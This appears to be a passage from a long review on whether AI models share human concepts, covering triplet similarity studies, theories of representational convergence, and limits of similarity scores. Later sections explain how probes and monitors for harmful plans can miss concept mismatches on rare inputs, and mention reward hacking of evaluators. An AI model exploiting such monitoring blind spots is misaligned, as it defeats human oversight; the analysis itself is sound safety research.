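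In a 2025 follow-up in *Nature*, Muttenthaler and colleagues looked for the source of the disagreement. They collected new human choices on three types of triplet: objects from broadly different categories, objects within one category, and objects that test where one category ends and another begins. They then fitted a transformation to one large model using the THINGS data, which brought it to 61.7% on that test. This teacher model labelled ten million triplets of ImageNet pictures with human-like choices, and the researchers fine-tuned the other models to reproduce those labels.

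| Type of triplet | Models before | Models after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The models can exceed the human figure because they are scored on matching the majority choice, which an individual often doesn't share. Before fine-tuning, they did best at telling categories apart, which is what image classifiers learn to do. They did much worse on abstract relations, such as dogs and fish both being animate. Fine-tuning also made the models' uncertainty more like people's. For broadly different categories, the correlation between the models' uncertainty and how long people took to answer rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to about 0.5.

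Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of Google's larger, general-purpose multimodal models, matched human judgments about as well as the better vision models or slightly better, and clearly worse than the fine-tuned ones. Both are now old, so newer models may do better, but the big gains in this research came from training on human choices. Ordinary training seems to give models much of the information behind human concepts without making them weigh it as people do. A fairly small set of human judgments can correct the weighting, at least for the kinds of objects the judgments cover.

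### What models share, and whether people share it

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether agreement among models predicts agreement with people. They computed how similarly each of 162 vision models represented every pair of 22,248 object photographs. They then broke each model's similarities down into 50 dimensions, which measure how strongly every picture shows some property. They scored each dimension by how consistently it appeared in the other models.

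People found the widely shared dimensions easier to interpret. Human raters saw a common object or meaning, sometimes mixed with a common appearance, in 80% of the most widely shared dimensions, but found no clear pattern in 78% of the least shared. The average model also matched 42% of human odd-one-out choices using only the more widely shared half of its dimensions, compared with 37% using the other half. These results support the idea that models and people converge on some of the same structure, although 42% is only about a quarter of the way from guessing to the ceiling.

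In the same study, however, neither a model's size nor its ImageNet accuracy predicted how widely shared its dimensions were. Idiosyncratic dimensions also contributed as much to a model's similarities as shared ones, so a model with many human-like dimensions can still rely heavily on others that people can't interpret.

A model's dimension can seem to fit a human label without matching the human concept. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) compares 68 dimensions derived from human choices with 70 derived from the choices of VGG-16, an older image classifier. The similarities from the two sets correlated at 0.55 overall, and the best-matched dimensions reached 0.80. One pair of dimensions seemed to be about animals, but some pictures of animals scored very low on the network's version, while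 cages, mesh and various natural objects scored high. Cages may score high because they often appear in photographs of animals.

Standard tools for interpreting networks had not exposed such mismatches. The researchers made heat maps of the image regions that drove a dimension, and generated artificial pictures that scored as high as possible on it. Both methods seemed to confirm the human labels. Only a picture-by-picture comparison with people showed where the network's concepts differed from theirs. The network and people also made the same choice for different reasons in a sizable fraction of triplets, so a high odd-one-out score doesn't rule out a mismatch. This resembles the chatbot whose "harmful" pattern tracked the wording of requests, except that here the mistake was harmless and the researchers had human data to reveal it.

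### Language models on the same test

Language models look more human on this task than vision models do. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave 4.7 million triplets of objects to GPT-3.5, as written descriptions, and to Gemini Pro Vision, as pictures. They fitted 66 dimensions to each model's answers. Most were easy to interpret, and included animals, food and electronics. Thirty-one of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's had a correlation above 0.4 with one of the 66 dimensions derived from human answers.

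Du and colleagues call this substantial alignment, but the threshold is low. At a correlation of 0.4, one dimension accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other. Their dimensions also predicted 57% of GPT-3.5's choices and 63% of Gemini's on new triplets. Because these were the models' choices rather than people's, the figures show that the models answered systematically but not that they answered as people would.

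The language models relied on appearance less than people do, whereas the image classifier VGG-16 relied on it more. People had dimensions for red, black and tubular things that neither language model clearly had, while the language models had separate dimensions for livestock, headwear and frozen treats. In one case, people chose by redness and the language model chose by whether the objects were protective. GPT-3.5 was given only names and descriptions, so its lack of colour dimensions is unsurprising, but Gemini was given the pictures and still had no specific dimensions for colours.

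A model's answers can match human judgments more closely than its internal representations do. Du and colleagues compared both with human similarity judgments on 48 objects. For Qwen2-VL, an open model that handles pictures and text, similarities inferred from its answers correlated at 0.70 with human judgments, but similarities computed from its internal representations correlated at only 0.42. For the text-only model Llama 3.1, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49. This matters for oversight because probes read the representations, so good answers about which objects are alike don't guarantee that a probe will find the concept those answers suggest.

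*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) studied how language models trained only to predict text infer concepts from context. Their representations converged on a shared structure that did not depend on the context. This structure predicted human judgments and resembled patterns of brain activity, so learning human-like concepts does not seem to require a body or eyes.

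An older study, *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), found much less stability. It used several tasks to estimate how people and models organize the same 30 items. A three-dimensional map fitted to human triplet judgments predicted new judgments with 75% accuracy, matching the level of agreement between people. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) summarizes the comparison as showing that human conceptual structure stayed consistent across cultures, while that of language models varied with the task. The older and newer findings may be compatible, since the newer study looked for stability across contexts within one kind of task. If a model's conceptual structure does change with the task, checking a concept under one kind of prompt reveals little about how the model will apply it under another.

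### Categories and their typical members

People sort things into categories and judge some members to be better examples than others. For example, they consider an orange a more typical fruit than a squash. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested models on both abilities, using data from three classic psychology studies of the 1970s, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories.

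The researchers first sorted each model's representations of the items into clusters using k-means, an algorithm that looks for tight groups. They then scored how well the clusters matched the human categories, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. All of the more than 40 language models scored above chance, averaging about 0.55 at each model's best layer. Larger models did not always score higher. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger. Even Word2Vec and GloVe, which predate modern language models and assign each word one fixed list of numbers, came close to the best scores of recent models.

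Models matched human judgments less well on typicality, where the correlation with human ratings was below 0.2 for most models. A model can group both oranges and squash with fruits but capture little information about which one people consider the better example.

These typicality figures may understate what the models have learned. They are based on each word's input-layer representation, before the rest of the network has processed the word in context. Shani and colleagues could also test only models with open internals, none larger than 72 billion parameters. The low correlations are therefore good evidence about how these models store words, but weaker evidence about the concepts a frontier model uses while reasoning.

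The study explains the mismatch in terms of compression. Its measure is the sum of the information that categories keep about individual items and the spread of items within each category, and a lower total counts as more efficient. By this measure the models are more efficient than people, who seem to keep extra detail because it is useful in varied situations. If that is right, it is a problem for the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that human concepts are roughly the efficient summaries any limited mind would choose. But the models' clusters come from k-means, which works by making the spread within clusters small, and that spread is one of the two terms in the measure. This gives the models' clusters an advantage that may have little to do with how models and people think.

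### Brain recordings

Du and colleagues compared models with brain scans of people looking at photographs. When they compared similarities in each model with similarities across small regions of the brain, GPT-3.5's dimensions did about 60% as well as dimensions derived from human choices, and Gemini's did about 85% as well. When they fitted the dimensions to each point in the brain separately, GPT-3.5 reached 90% of the human dimensions' performance and Gemini nearly matched it. The second method can reweight each dimension at every point, so a model can do well if it contains the right information, even if it weights that information differently from the brain.

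Larger models do not reliably fit brains better. In the 2026 study of 162 vision models, Mahner and colleagues found that models with more widely shared dimensions better predicted activity in part of the visual cortex of two macaques, but a model's size did not predict how widely shared its dimensions were. They also cite earlier work suggesting that the data and the training objective often matter more than scale once researchers control for other factors.

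Fitting the brain well is also different from agreeing with what people say. *Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (2025) claims that a multimodal model captures the brain's organization of emotions more accurately than people's own reports do. The study simulated the human odd-one-out choices from ratings of videos, so the comparison is indirect. Even if the claim holds, people overseeing an AI system would rely on their judgments, so a model that matched their brains better than their judgments could still surprise them.

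### How much comes from human data

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they would be expected to pick up how people group things. *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* reports that these models organize concepts in strikingly similar ways to human-compiled knowledge bases such as Wikidata. The models may have learned the structure of the world or the structure of human descriptions of it, and comparisons with human judgments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

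Vision models have human influences too, often including the labels on their training pictures. The 2026 study compared 25 networks with the same architecture and training pictures but different tasks. Networks trained to recognize objects or scenes had the most widely shared dimensions, and one trained to remove noise from pictures had the least widely shared. Human categories in the training task therefore seem to increase what models have in common, but they don't fully explain it, since models trained without labels also had widely shared dimensions. Mahner and colleagues note, however, that all 162 models are biased towards tasks that people find useful.

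If models match people because they learned from human descriptions, the match should be most reliable on subjects people have written a lot about, and least reliable on new technologies or plans that nobody has described. Future comparisons may be even harder to interpret. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) uses the dimensions behind human odd-one-out choices to align multimodal models with people. Once models train on such data, researchers can't use the models' agreement with it to infer what they would have learned otherwise.

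AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules and no human games, and became stronger than any human player. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained probes on its representations and found that the probes could predict many human chess concepts, such as which side is ahead in material. This is some of the better evidence for natural abstractions, although chess has fixed rules and a single definition of winning that people and the program share.

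AlphaZero also had concepts that strong players did not know. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut and colleagues (2025) searched its representations for patterns unusual in human play and kept only those that another network could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated these concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves, and did better on other positions of the same kind. So people can learn some unfamiliar concepts from a superhuman system. The study does not show how many others they could not learn, because it discarded concepts that were hard to teach.

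### From everyday objects to harm and consent

The odd-one-out studies provide little evidence about concepts such as harm, consent or honesty, because THINGS was designed to include only concrete nouns that people can easily identify in a photograph. A zucchini can be identified by how it looks, but whether a surgeon's cut is an assault depends on what the patient agreed to, and whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believed. Two scenes can therefore look identical when only one shows an assault. Harm also covers things that look nothing alike, such as a forged signature and a gas leak. Before fine-tuning, vision models were much weaker on relations between dissimilar things than on category boundaries.

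Agreement between models and people also varies across other visual judgments. In *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, GPT-4o matched people on 47% of triplets of materials, where chance was 33%. The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were excellent at recognizing objects but bad at comparing unfamiliar shapes or the lengths of lines. However, *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* found that models with various designs and training could match human judgments of shapes well, although the depth of the best match varied between networks. Results on familiar objects are a poor guide to how well models will match people in a new domain.

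Of these comparisons, the closest to value concepts is *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, in which Xu, Peng and colleagues compared how people and models represent about 4,442 words. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people closely outside the sensory and motor domains, including on emotion, but less closely on what people sense or do with their bodies. This is encouraging for a concept like betrayal, which depends more on emotion than on touch or smell. But ratings of single words do not test where a concept's boundary lies. A model could rate "betrayal" exactly as people do and still fail to recognize a betrayal in a contract whose wording does not hint at it.

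## Theories of why training would produce shared representations

Comparisons of models with one another and with people show how much they agree, but not why. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which differ on whether the agreement should persist when the data or training method changes.

### Three pressures towards agreement

Huh and colleagues propose that three pressures push models together as they grow.

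One theory is that training on more tasks leads models to similar representations. A model that only has to tell cats from cars can look for wheels, but wheels don't help it tell cats from dogs. Each added task rules out some representations, so fewer work for a model that must do many tasks. The argument assumes that the tasks depend on a common structure, as tasks about the same world might. It also assumes that the remaining representations are similar, which doesn't follow from there being few of them.

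Another possible cause of shared representations is model size. Suppose a training objective has a single best representation. Two small networks of different designs may both be unable to express it, so they end up with different approximations. Two large networks can both come close to it, and therefore to each other. This requires enough data and a training method that finds the optimum. If the models have different objectives, those objectives must also have nearly the same optimum.

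Even then, a network with billions of parameters could produce the same outputs in many convoluted ways. Huh and colleagues therefore add that training favours simple solutions, more strongly in bigger networks. This would lead to shared representations only if a solution that is simple for one design is also simple for another.

Even very simple networks need some preference of this kind to arrive at shared representations. Suppose a network encodes how green and how animal-like a thing is. One layer could multiply the greenness by ten and the next could divide it by ten. The outputs would stay the same, but between those two steps a lizard would be represented as more similar to a lettuce than to a dog. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) use the general form of this trick to show that almost all equally accurate solutions for deep linear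 networks, whose layers only multiply and add, have representations that don't match one another.

They then prove that training should nevertheless pick solutions that match. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a network in small jumps based on a few examples at a time. To a first approximation, this minimizes

loss + η · E‖∇ℓ‖²

where η is the size of the jumps and ∇ℓ is the gradient for a single example, which measures how strongly that example pulls on the network's parameters. Among equally accurate solutions, the extra term selects those with the weakest pulls. In this model, all such solutions have the same similarities between inputs, up to an overall scale. The two networks can differ in depth and width, and can receive differently transformed versions of the same data.

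Ziyin and Chuang attribute the agreement entirely to this side effect of training. Their proof assumes that every transformation of the data is reversible and that label errors are independent of the inputs, and they identify at least six ways to break the result. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) studies the same kind of network and proves that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, leads to representations that don't match. Huh and colleagues had listed weight decay as a possible source of the preference for simple solutions. But a penalty on large weights did produce agreement in the linear autoencoders that Shi and colleagues trained. A preference for simple solutions can therefore help or hurt agreement, depending on the network and on what training treats as simple.

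### A similarity structure from co-occurrence

Huh and colleagues also use an idealized world to describe what models might be converging on. This world is a sequence of discrete events, and each kind of observation, such as a picture or a sentence, corresponds one-to-one with the events. Each event therefore has exactly one picture and one description, which no other event shares.

A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations. Some pairs come from nearby moments and the rest from moments drawn independently, and the model must tell which are which. Its only tool is the inner product of the two representations. The best it can do is to make that inner product equal, up to a constant, to the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two events:

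PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

P(a, b) is the probability that two nearby moments show a and b, and P(a) is the probability that a single moment shows a. PMI is zero if the events are unrelated, positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance, and negative if they occur together less often.

Suppose rain fills 10% of moments and open umbrellas appear in 4%. If the two were unrelated, 0.4% of nearby pairs would show rain and an umbrella. If the true figure is 3%, the ratio is 7.5 and the PMI is log 7.5, or about 2.0 with natural logarithms. One-to-one observation only relabels events, so it changes none of these probabilities. A learner that sees only pictures and one that reads only sentences would therefore arrive at the same PMI for every pair and agree on all similarities. Measurements of real image and text models have found far less agreement.

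The result fails when observation loses information. Suppose beach parasols also appear in 4% of moments, and parasols and rain make up only 0.1% of nearby pairs, which gives a PMI of about −1.4. If the text uses "umbrella" for both objects, the word appears in 8% of moments, and "umbrella" and rain make up 3.1% of nearby pairs, which gives a PMI of about 1.4. The text model then has one value where the picture model has two, 2.0 and −1.4, and more data and larger models would not close this gap.

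Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof covers only observations that lose no information. They suggest, without proving it, that in other cases agreement rises to a limit set by the information the two signals share and by each model's capacity. When they tested the idea on colours, representations they built from how colours occur together in pictures and others learned from text both roughly reproduced the similarities people perceive between colours.

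### Representations as leading eigenfunctions

Most models don't train on pairs of nearby events. *Contextures* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) offers an account that covers many more training methods. It starts from the fact that training pairs each input with a "context", which can be a label, a caption, a distorted copy of a picture or a text with words missing.

Two inputs are related if they tend to go with the same contexts. Draw a context at random, then draw two inputs that go with it, and let P(x, x′) be the probability of getting x and x′. The strength of their relation is

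k(x, x′) = P(x, x′) / (P(x) · P(x′))

which has the same form as PMI before the logarithm. An eigenfunction of k assigns a number to every input, in such a way that averaging the numbers with k as the weight returns the same numbers multiplied by a constant. That constant, the eigenvalue, measures how much of the relation between inputs and contexts the function captures.

In an example with four equally common pictures of animals and vehicles, k is 2 for a picture paired with itself, 1.2 for two different pictures of the same kind, and 0.4 for an animal paired with a vehicle.

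| Distinction | Cat | Dog | Car | Bus | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or vehicle | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.6 |
| Cat or dog | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Car or bus | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |

For the cat in the first row, the weighted average is (2 + 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.4) / 4 = 0.6. A model that can store only one number per picture should store whether the picture shows an animal or a vehicle. With three numbers, it can keep all three distinctions. Zhai and colleagues prove that many forms of supervised and self-supervised learning aim at the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues, though some loss functions alter the weighting. These functions are also the best ones for tasks compatible with the context.

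On this account, two models that train on the same inputs and contexts should learn the same distinctions once they are large enough. Beyond that size, growth brings diminishing returns, and progress requires better contexts. Models trained with different contexts, such as captions for one and rotated copies of pictures for the other, need not learn the same distinctions.

The theory also leaves open how a model combines the distinctions it has learned. A model can stretch or mix them without losing information, so two optimal models can differ in how far apart they place the same inputs. This fits the finding that vision models contain much of the information behind human similarity judgments but weight it differently than people do.

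The account assumes that the model is expressive enough, that training finds the optimum and that the distribution of inputs stays fixed. In a doctoral thesis also called *Contextures* (2025), Zhai examines changes in that distribution and concludes that generalizing well under them is extremely hard. The usual remedy of giving some training examples more weight often doesn't work as expected.

### Strong alignment from hard tasks

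The argument from many tasks assumes that the few remaining solutions are alike. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves a version of that claim under explicit conditions. The title refers to the principle that harder tasks have fewer solutions.

They call two networks weakly aligned at a layer if stretching, rotating and shifting one network's representation turns it into the other's, and strongly aligned if individual units match, apart from a change of scale.

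Weak alignment on both sides of a layer of units can imply strong alignment at that layer. A common type of unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs unchanged, so a graph of its output bends at zero. Stretching, rotating and shifting cannot create or remove a bend. If two networks match in the weak sense both before and after these units act, the bends must therefore fall in the same places, so the units that cause them must match.

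This applies only to units whose bends make a difference on the task. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by m, the smallest number of such units that a network of the given design needs at that layer to perform well enough. If the layer has d units, at least a fraction m/d of them must match. In a layer of 100 units, a task that needs 80 guarantees that at least 80% match, while a task that needs ten guarantees only 10%.

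Their other main result is that if two networks are weakly aligned at the last layer, strong alignment spreads backwards one layer at a time. This requires that no layer contain redundant units and that the parameters avoid certain exceptional values. Such values are vanishingly rare among all possible parameters, but training might still lead to them. Yamins and Nayebi leave checking both conditions to future work.

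The ban on redundant units is hard to reconcile with the argument from model size. Adding units to a layer raises d, so the guaranteed share m/d falls unless the task also becomes harder. In the version for imperfect matches, the possible error also multiplies from layer to layer, so the guarantee can become meaningless in a deep network. The result assumes that the networks already agree at the last layer, so it cannot explain why two models would agree on which plans are harmful.

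The theory suggests that a low similarity score doesn't prove two networks use different concepts. If one network has ten copies of a unit and another has only one, all their units match, but their RSA score can still be low.

### Shared reality or shared human data

Even if these theories are right, models might share something other than the structure of reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not reached a consensus on what the representations converge to. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that models share structure but deny that this structure reveals reality at a fundamental level.

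One of their examples is the word "dragon". In English it lies near "serpent" and "monster", in Portuguese its equivalent lies near the words for those creatures, and pictures of dragons lie near pictures of serpents and monsters. These representations agree even though dragons don't exist. They add that many philosophers think words such as "good" and "ought" don't describe the world, and that many of those who disagree think such words describe nothing fundamental.

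One theory attributes the agreement between models' concepts and human concepts to how people produce data. Things occur together in human experience, people write about and photograph what they experience, and models learn the resulting patterns. Pictures and text also pass through equipment built for human senses. Ordinary cameras record only wavelengths of about 380 to 780 nanometres, and compression discards details that people rarely notice. An intelligence from another planet might learn a quite different structure from its own data.

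Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a related difficulty, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose a pattern in a network switches on for dogs, but also for horses in poor light. It might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "dog or badly lit horse" and always be right. Finding the same pattern in a second network doesn't settle which it represents. Similarly, two chatbots could share a pattern that tracks how harmful requests usually sound without that pattern being a concept of harm. Landau and Keren think that what a pattern represents depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it, so researchers would also have to study that use.

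Huh and colleagues can avoid part of the objection because they allow that "reality" may mean only the probabilities with which observations occur together. That makes their claim statistical rather than metaphysical, but those probabilities may be specific to human data.

The best reply is to look for convergence in data that depend less on human perception. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compares 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins, whose inputs range from strings of characters to three-dimensional atomic coordinates. Their representations were significantly aligned, and became more similar as the models' performance improved. *The Platonic Universe* (2025) proposes astronomy as another test, because physics provides an external reference for what the models should learn. People still choose the datasets and design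 the models, but the limits of human eyesight would not easily explain why different models represent molecules similarly. AlphaZero also supports this reply, because it learned human-like chess concepts without human games.

Ramidi and Scharp's causal explanation also starts with the world. Words such as "mountain" and "trail" occur together because hikers find mountains and trails together. Human data can therefore reflect real structure in the world, even if human interests determine which parts of it people record.

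### Concepts of value

The natural abstraction hypothesis is most plausible for molecules, but the worry about AI goals concerns concepts such as harm and consent. A protein model does not need a concept of consent, but a language model has to predict people, so some concept of what they want should help it, as the commenter who answered Yudkowsky argued, even though nothing in physics favours that concept.

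Such a concept might also extend to new cases. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that values have a rational structure, since people value many things as a means to others. An observer who knows that someone values health can infer that they would rather not have the flu. People can likewise predict that others would want to avoid a catastrophe nobody has discussed, because it would destroy so much else they care about. A model that could reason this way would not need an example of every disaster to infer that people would want to avoid it. It would still have to recognize when a plan leads to one, and the inference is less helpful where people's basic values conflict.

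The theories give less reason to expect models to draw the right boundaries between concepts. In the eigenfunction account, training ranks distinctions by how much they explain about the data, regardless of how important they are to people. Harmful requests and requests that merely sound harmful overlap heavily in ordinary text, so the difference between them may have a small eigenvalue. A model with limited room might drop it, as the model with one number per picture dropped the difference between cats and dogs. Larger models have room for more distinctions, so there is reason to expect improvement with scale, but a model of any size would still miss a distinction that the training contexts never reveal.

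Human feedback can add a context where the distinction matters more. Zhai and colleagues say that scaling alone doesn't produce every ability, so models need extra signals, such as alignment training. But as Wentworth noted, human feedback is only a proxy for what people value. Two models trained on it could agree perfectly because both had learned to predict the raters' judgments.

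## What an average similarity score says about rare inputs

Training may push models towards shared representations, but researchers have measured the agreement as an average over a sample. Without further assumptions, a high average hardly limits how much two models, or a model and people, can disagree on rare inputs. Several assumptions would give a real limit, but most are hard to check or clearly false for the concepts that matter.

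### What a sample leaves out

The best-known comparisons of image and text models use 1,024 Wikipedia items. Suppose that some kind of input has a probability of 1 in 100,000 under the distribution that the sample comes from. The chance that the sample contains none of them is

(1 − 0.00001)^1024 ≈ 0.99

So in about 99 samples out of 100, the score would be the same no matter how differently the two models treated such inputs. A researcher would need about 300,000 items to have a 95% chance of including at least one such input.

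A larger sample would include the rare inputs but give them very little weight. Suppose two models agree on every neighbour of every input in a collection of a million texts, except for 100 plans for harmful projects. One model groups these plans by the harm they would do and the other by the type of engineering, so each plan has entirely different nearest neighbours in the two models. Suppose also that the plans are neighbours only of one another, so the disagreement doesn't change the neighbours of any other text. Then

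mutual kNN = (999,900 × 1 + 100 × 0) / 1,000,000 = 0.9999

Complete disagreement about the plans has lowered the score by 0.0001. RSA would barely change either, because only about 0.02% of all pairs include one of the plans. Scrambling the distances for all those pairs could lower a perfect score by only about 0.001. CKA could fall further if the plans had unusually large representations, because large entries affect it most.

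An average score limits how many inputs can have no neighbours in common between the two representations. If mutual kNN is 0.99, at most 1% of the sampled inputs can have none in common. At 0.16, the highest score Huh and colleagues found between pictures and text, up to 84% could have none. But the average doesn't show which inputs those are, so the dangerous ones could all be among them.

Adding more data from the same source doesn't solve this. Yamins and Nayebi point out that as a random sample grows, its CKA approaches the true score for the distribution it comes from, while the CKA of a biased sample approaches the score for a different one. Another million Wikipedia items would give a more precise score for Wikipedia, which could still be far from the score for engineering plans.

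### From the test distribution to another one

Similarity scores describe how models relate inputs to each other, but a monitor for harmful plans depends on where a concept's boundary lies. Suppose researchers measure that directly. Let e be the probability that the model's concept and the human concept disagree on an input drawn from P, the distribution used in testing. The system later meets inputs from another distribution, Q. If no input is more than B times as likely under Q as under P, then

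disagreement under Q = Σ Q(x) ≤ B · Σ P(x) = B · e

where both sums run over the inputs on which the concepts disagree. With e = 0.001 and B = 10, the concepts disagree on at most 1% of the new inputs. With B = 1,000, the bound is 1, which is no limit at all, since no probability can exceed 1. Nobody can tighten the bound without knowing where the disagreements are, because Q might favour exactly those inputs.

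B is easy to find when a system draws N plans from P and carries out the one it scores highest. A plan must be among the N draws to be chosen, so this procedure makes no plan more than N times as likely as it was under P. If the error rate under P is 1 in 1,000, choosing the best of 1,000 plans raises the upper bound on the error rate to 100%, which rules nothing out. Usually nobody knows B, and no finite B exists if Q includes inputs that P never produces, such as plans that use a technology invented after the tests.

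To guarantee at most 1% disagreement with B = 1,000, testers would have to show that e is no more than 1 in 100,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 random inputs with no disagreements. The human judgments would also have to be that reliable. People probably agree more often about harm than on the odd-one-out test, but even a 1% error rate among raters would hide a disagreement rate of 1 in 100,000.

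*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows how much data such guarantees can need. It tried to certify a property of a group of automated evaluators on school mathematics problems, using 80 pairs of data. The median estimate was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, so the certificate, though valid, was uninformative in all 855 cases. Shrinking the allowance to the size of the estimate would have taken about 100,000 pairs.

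### One concept among many readouts

A high score can hide disagreement about an important concept even when the sample contains plenty of relevant inputs. A readout is a formula that computes one number from a representation, such as a linear probe's estimate of how harmful a text is. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) proved that CKA and several related scores measure how well the best linear readouts from two models agree, averaged over many possible targets, so disagreement about one target can have little effect on the score.

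A target z assigns a number to each input in the sample, such as 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one. For each model, researchers find the linear readout that best fits the target, with a penalty on large weights. They then multiply the two readouts' outputs for each input and add up the products, which gives a large total if the readouts agree. With K and L as the two models' centred tables of inner products, this total is, apart from a constant,

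zᵀ K L z

The numerator of CKA is the agreement between the two models, averaged over random targets whose values for different inputs are uncorrelated. Dividing it by each model's agreement with itself gives CKA. Other penalties on the weights give other scores, including one based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which measures how closely two sets of representations are linearly related.

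In this average, "harmful or harmless" is only one target among a vast number, most of which assign numbers to inputs in ways nobody would care about. Suppose two models share ten directions of variation, each with variance 1. Each model also has an eleventh direction with variance 0.1, which in the first model separates harmful texts from harmless ones and in the second tracks the length of sentences. If harm is unrelated to sentence length and to the ten shared directions, then

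CKA = 10 / (10 + 0.1²) ≈ 0.999

A linear probe could read harm from the first model, but on the second it would do no better than guessing.

Rare concepts are especially easy to miss. If a direction has the value 1 where a concept applies and 0 elsewhere, its variance is 0.25 for a concept that applies to half of all inputs and about 0.001 for one that applies to 1 in 1,000. A shared direction adds the product of its variances in the two models to the numerator of CKA. The rare concept therefore contributes about 60,000 times less than the common one, unless the models represent it with much larger numbers.

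Harvey and colleagues also give a formula for the target on which two models agree least. Their agreement on that target is the smallest eigenvalue of (KL + LK)/2, so researchers could report a worst case as well as an average. But if the sample contains more inputs than a model's representation has dimensions, some target is always impossible to read from that model, and the worst case is zero or lower even for good models. Harvey and colleagues also raise a more useful option, which is to compare models on a fixed target of interest. If that target were harm, researchers would need reliable labels, and the result would still be an average over the labelled inputs.

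Yamins and Nayebi prove that if linear CKA is close to 1, rotating and rescaling one model's representations brings them close to the other's. In general, their upper bound on the remaining error shrinks only with the fourth root of 1 − CKA, so raising CKA from 0.99 to 0.9999 lowers the bound by a factor of about three. The error is also averaged over the sampled inputs.

An ordinary similarity score doesn't show which properties of the inputs produce the agreement. Two language models might represent the same requests as similar because both respond to the wording. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a test for this, counterfactual RSA. Researchers change each text's interpretation while keeping most of its words. They compare one model's distances between the original texts with the other model's distances between original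 and altered texts. A large fall in the score means the agreement was sensitive to the change in interpretation, while a small fall suggests it depended mostly on what stayed the same, such as the wording. The test can only reveal sensitivity to changes that researchers thought to make.

### Similar outputs from different representations

If two systems nearly always give the same answers, it is tempting to conclude that they use the same concepts. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied when this follows for a family of models that includes language models predicting the next word. Such a model represents an input x by a list of numbers f(x), and each possible output y has its own list g(y). The inner product f(x)·g(y) is called the logit of y, and the output probabilities are

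p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′.

Earlier work had established that if two models of this kind give exactly the same probabilities for every input and output, and the lists vary in every available direction, then one model's representation is an invertible linear transformation of the other's. Every linear probe that works on one model would then have an equivalent on the other.

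Separately trained models almost never match exactly. The usual measure of how close they are is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a single input is

KL = Σ p(y | x) · log [p(y | x) / p′(y | x)]

and which researchers average over inputs. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence while their representations are far from any linear match.

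Their construction swaps the positions of the outputs. In a simple version, four outputs are placed around a circle, in the order cat, dog, car, bus in model A and cat, car, dog, bus in model B. Each picture's representation lies in the direction of its correct output, so it moves when that output moves. Both models still classify every picture correctly. But in model A the cat pictures lie next to the dogs and opposite the cars, and the reverse is true in model B. No linear transformation turns one arrangement into the other.

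If the representations have length 1 and the output lists have length 10, the models assign these probabilities to a picture of a cat:

| Output | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 99.991% | 99.991% |
| Dog | 0.0045% | 0.0000002% |
| Car | 0.0000002% | 0.0045% |
| Bus | 0.0045% | 0.0045% |

Model A gives "dog" about 22,000 times the probability of "car", and model B does the reverse. The KL divergence is still only about 0.00045, because it weights each output by its probability, and both of these outputs are very unlikely. As the output lists grow longer, the divergence approaches zero while the pictures' representations don't change. Unlikely outputs barely affect this average, much as rare inputs barely affect a similarity score.

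Two models can therefore both come arbitrarily close to the best possible training score and still have dissimilar representations. In practice, Nielsen and colleagues found that some image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, had quite different representations despite performing about equally well. In experiments on artificial data, however, wider networks had more similar representations. This somewhat supports the idea that scale promotes agreement, although the proof shows that good performance alone doesn't guarantee it.

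### Measures that do limit the difference

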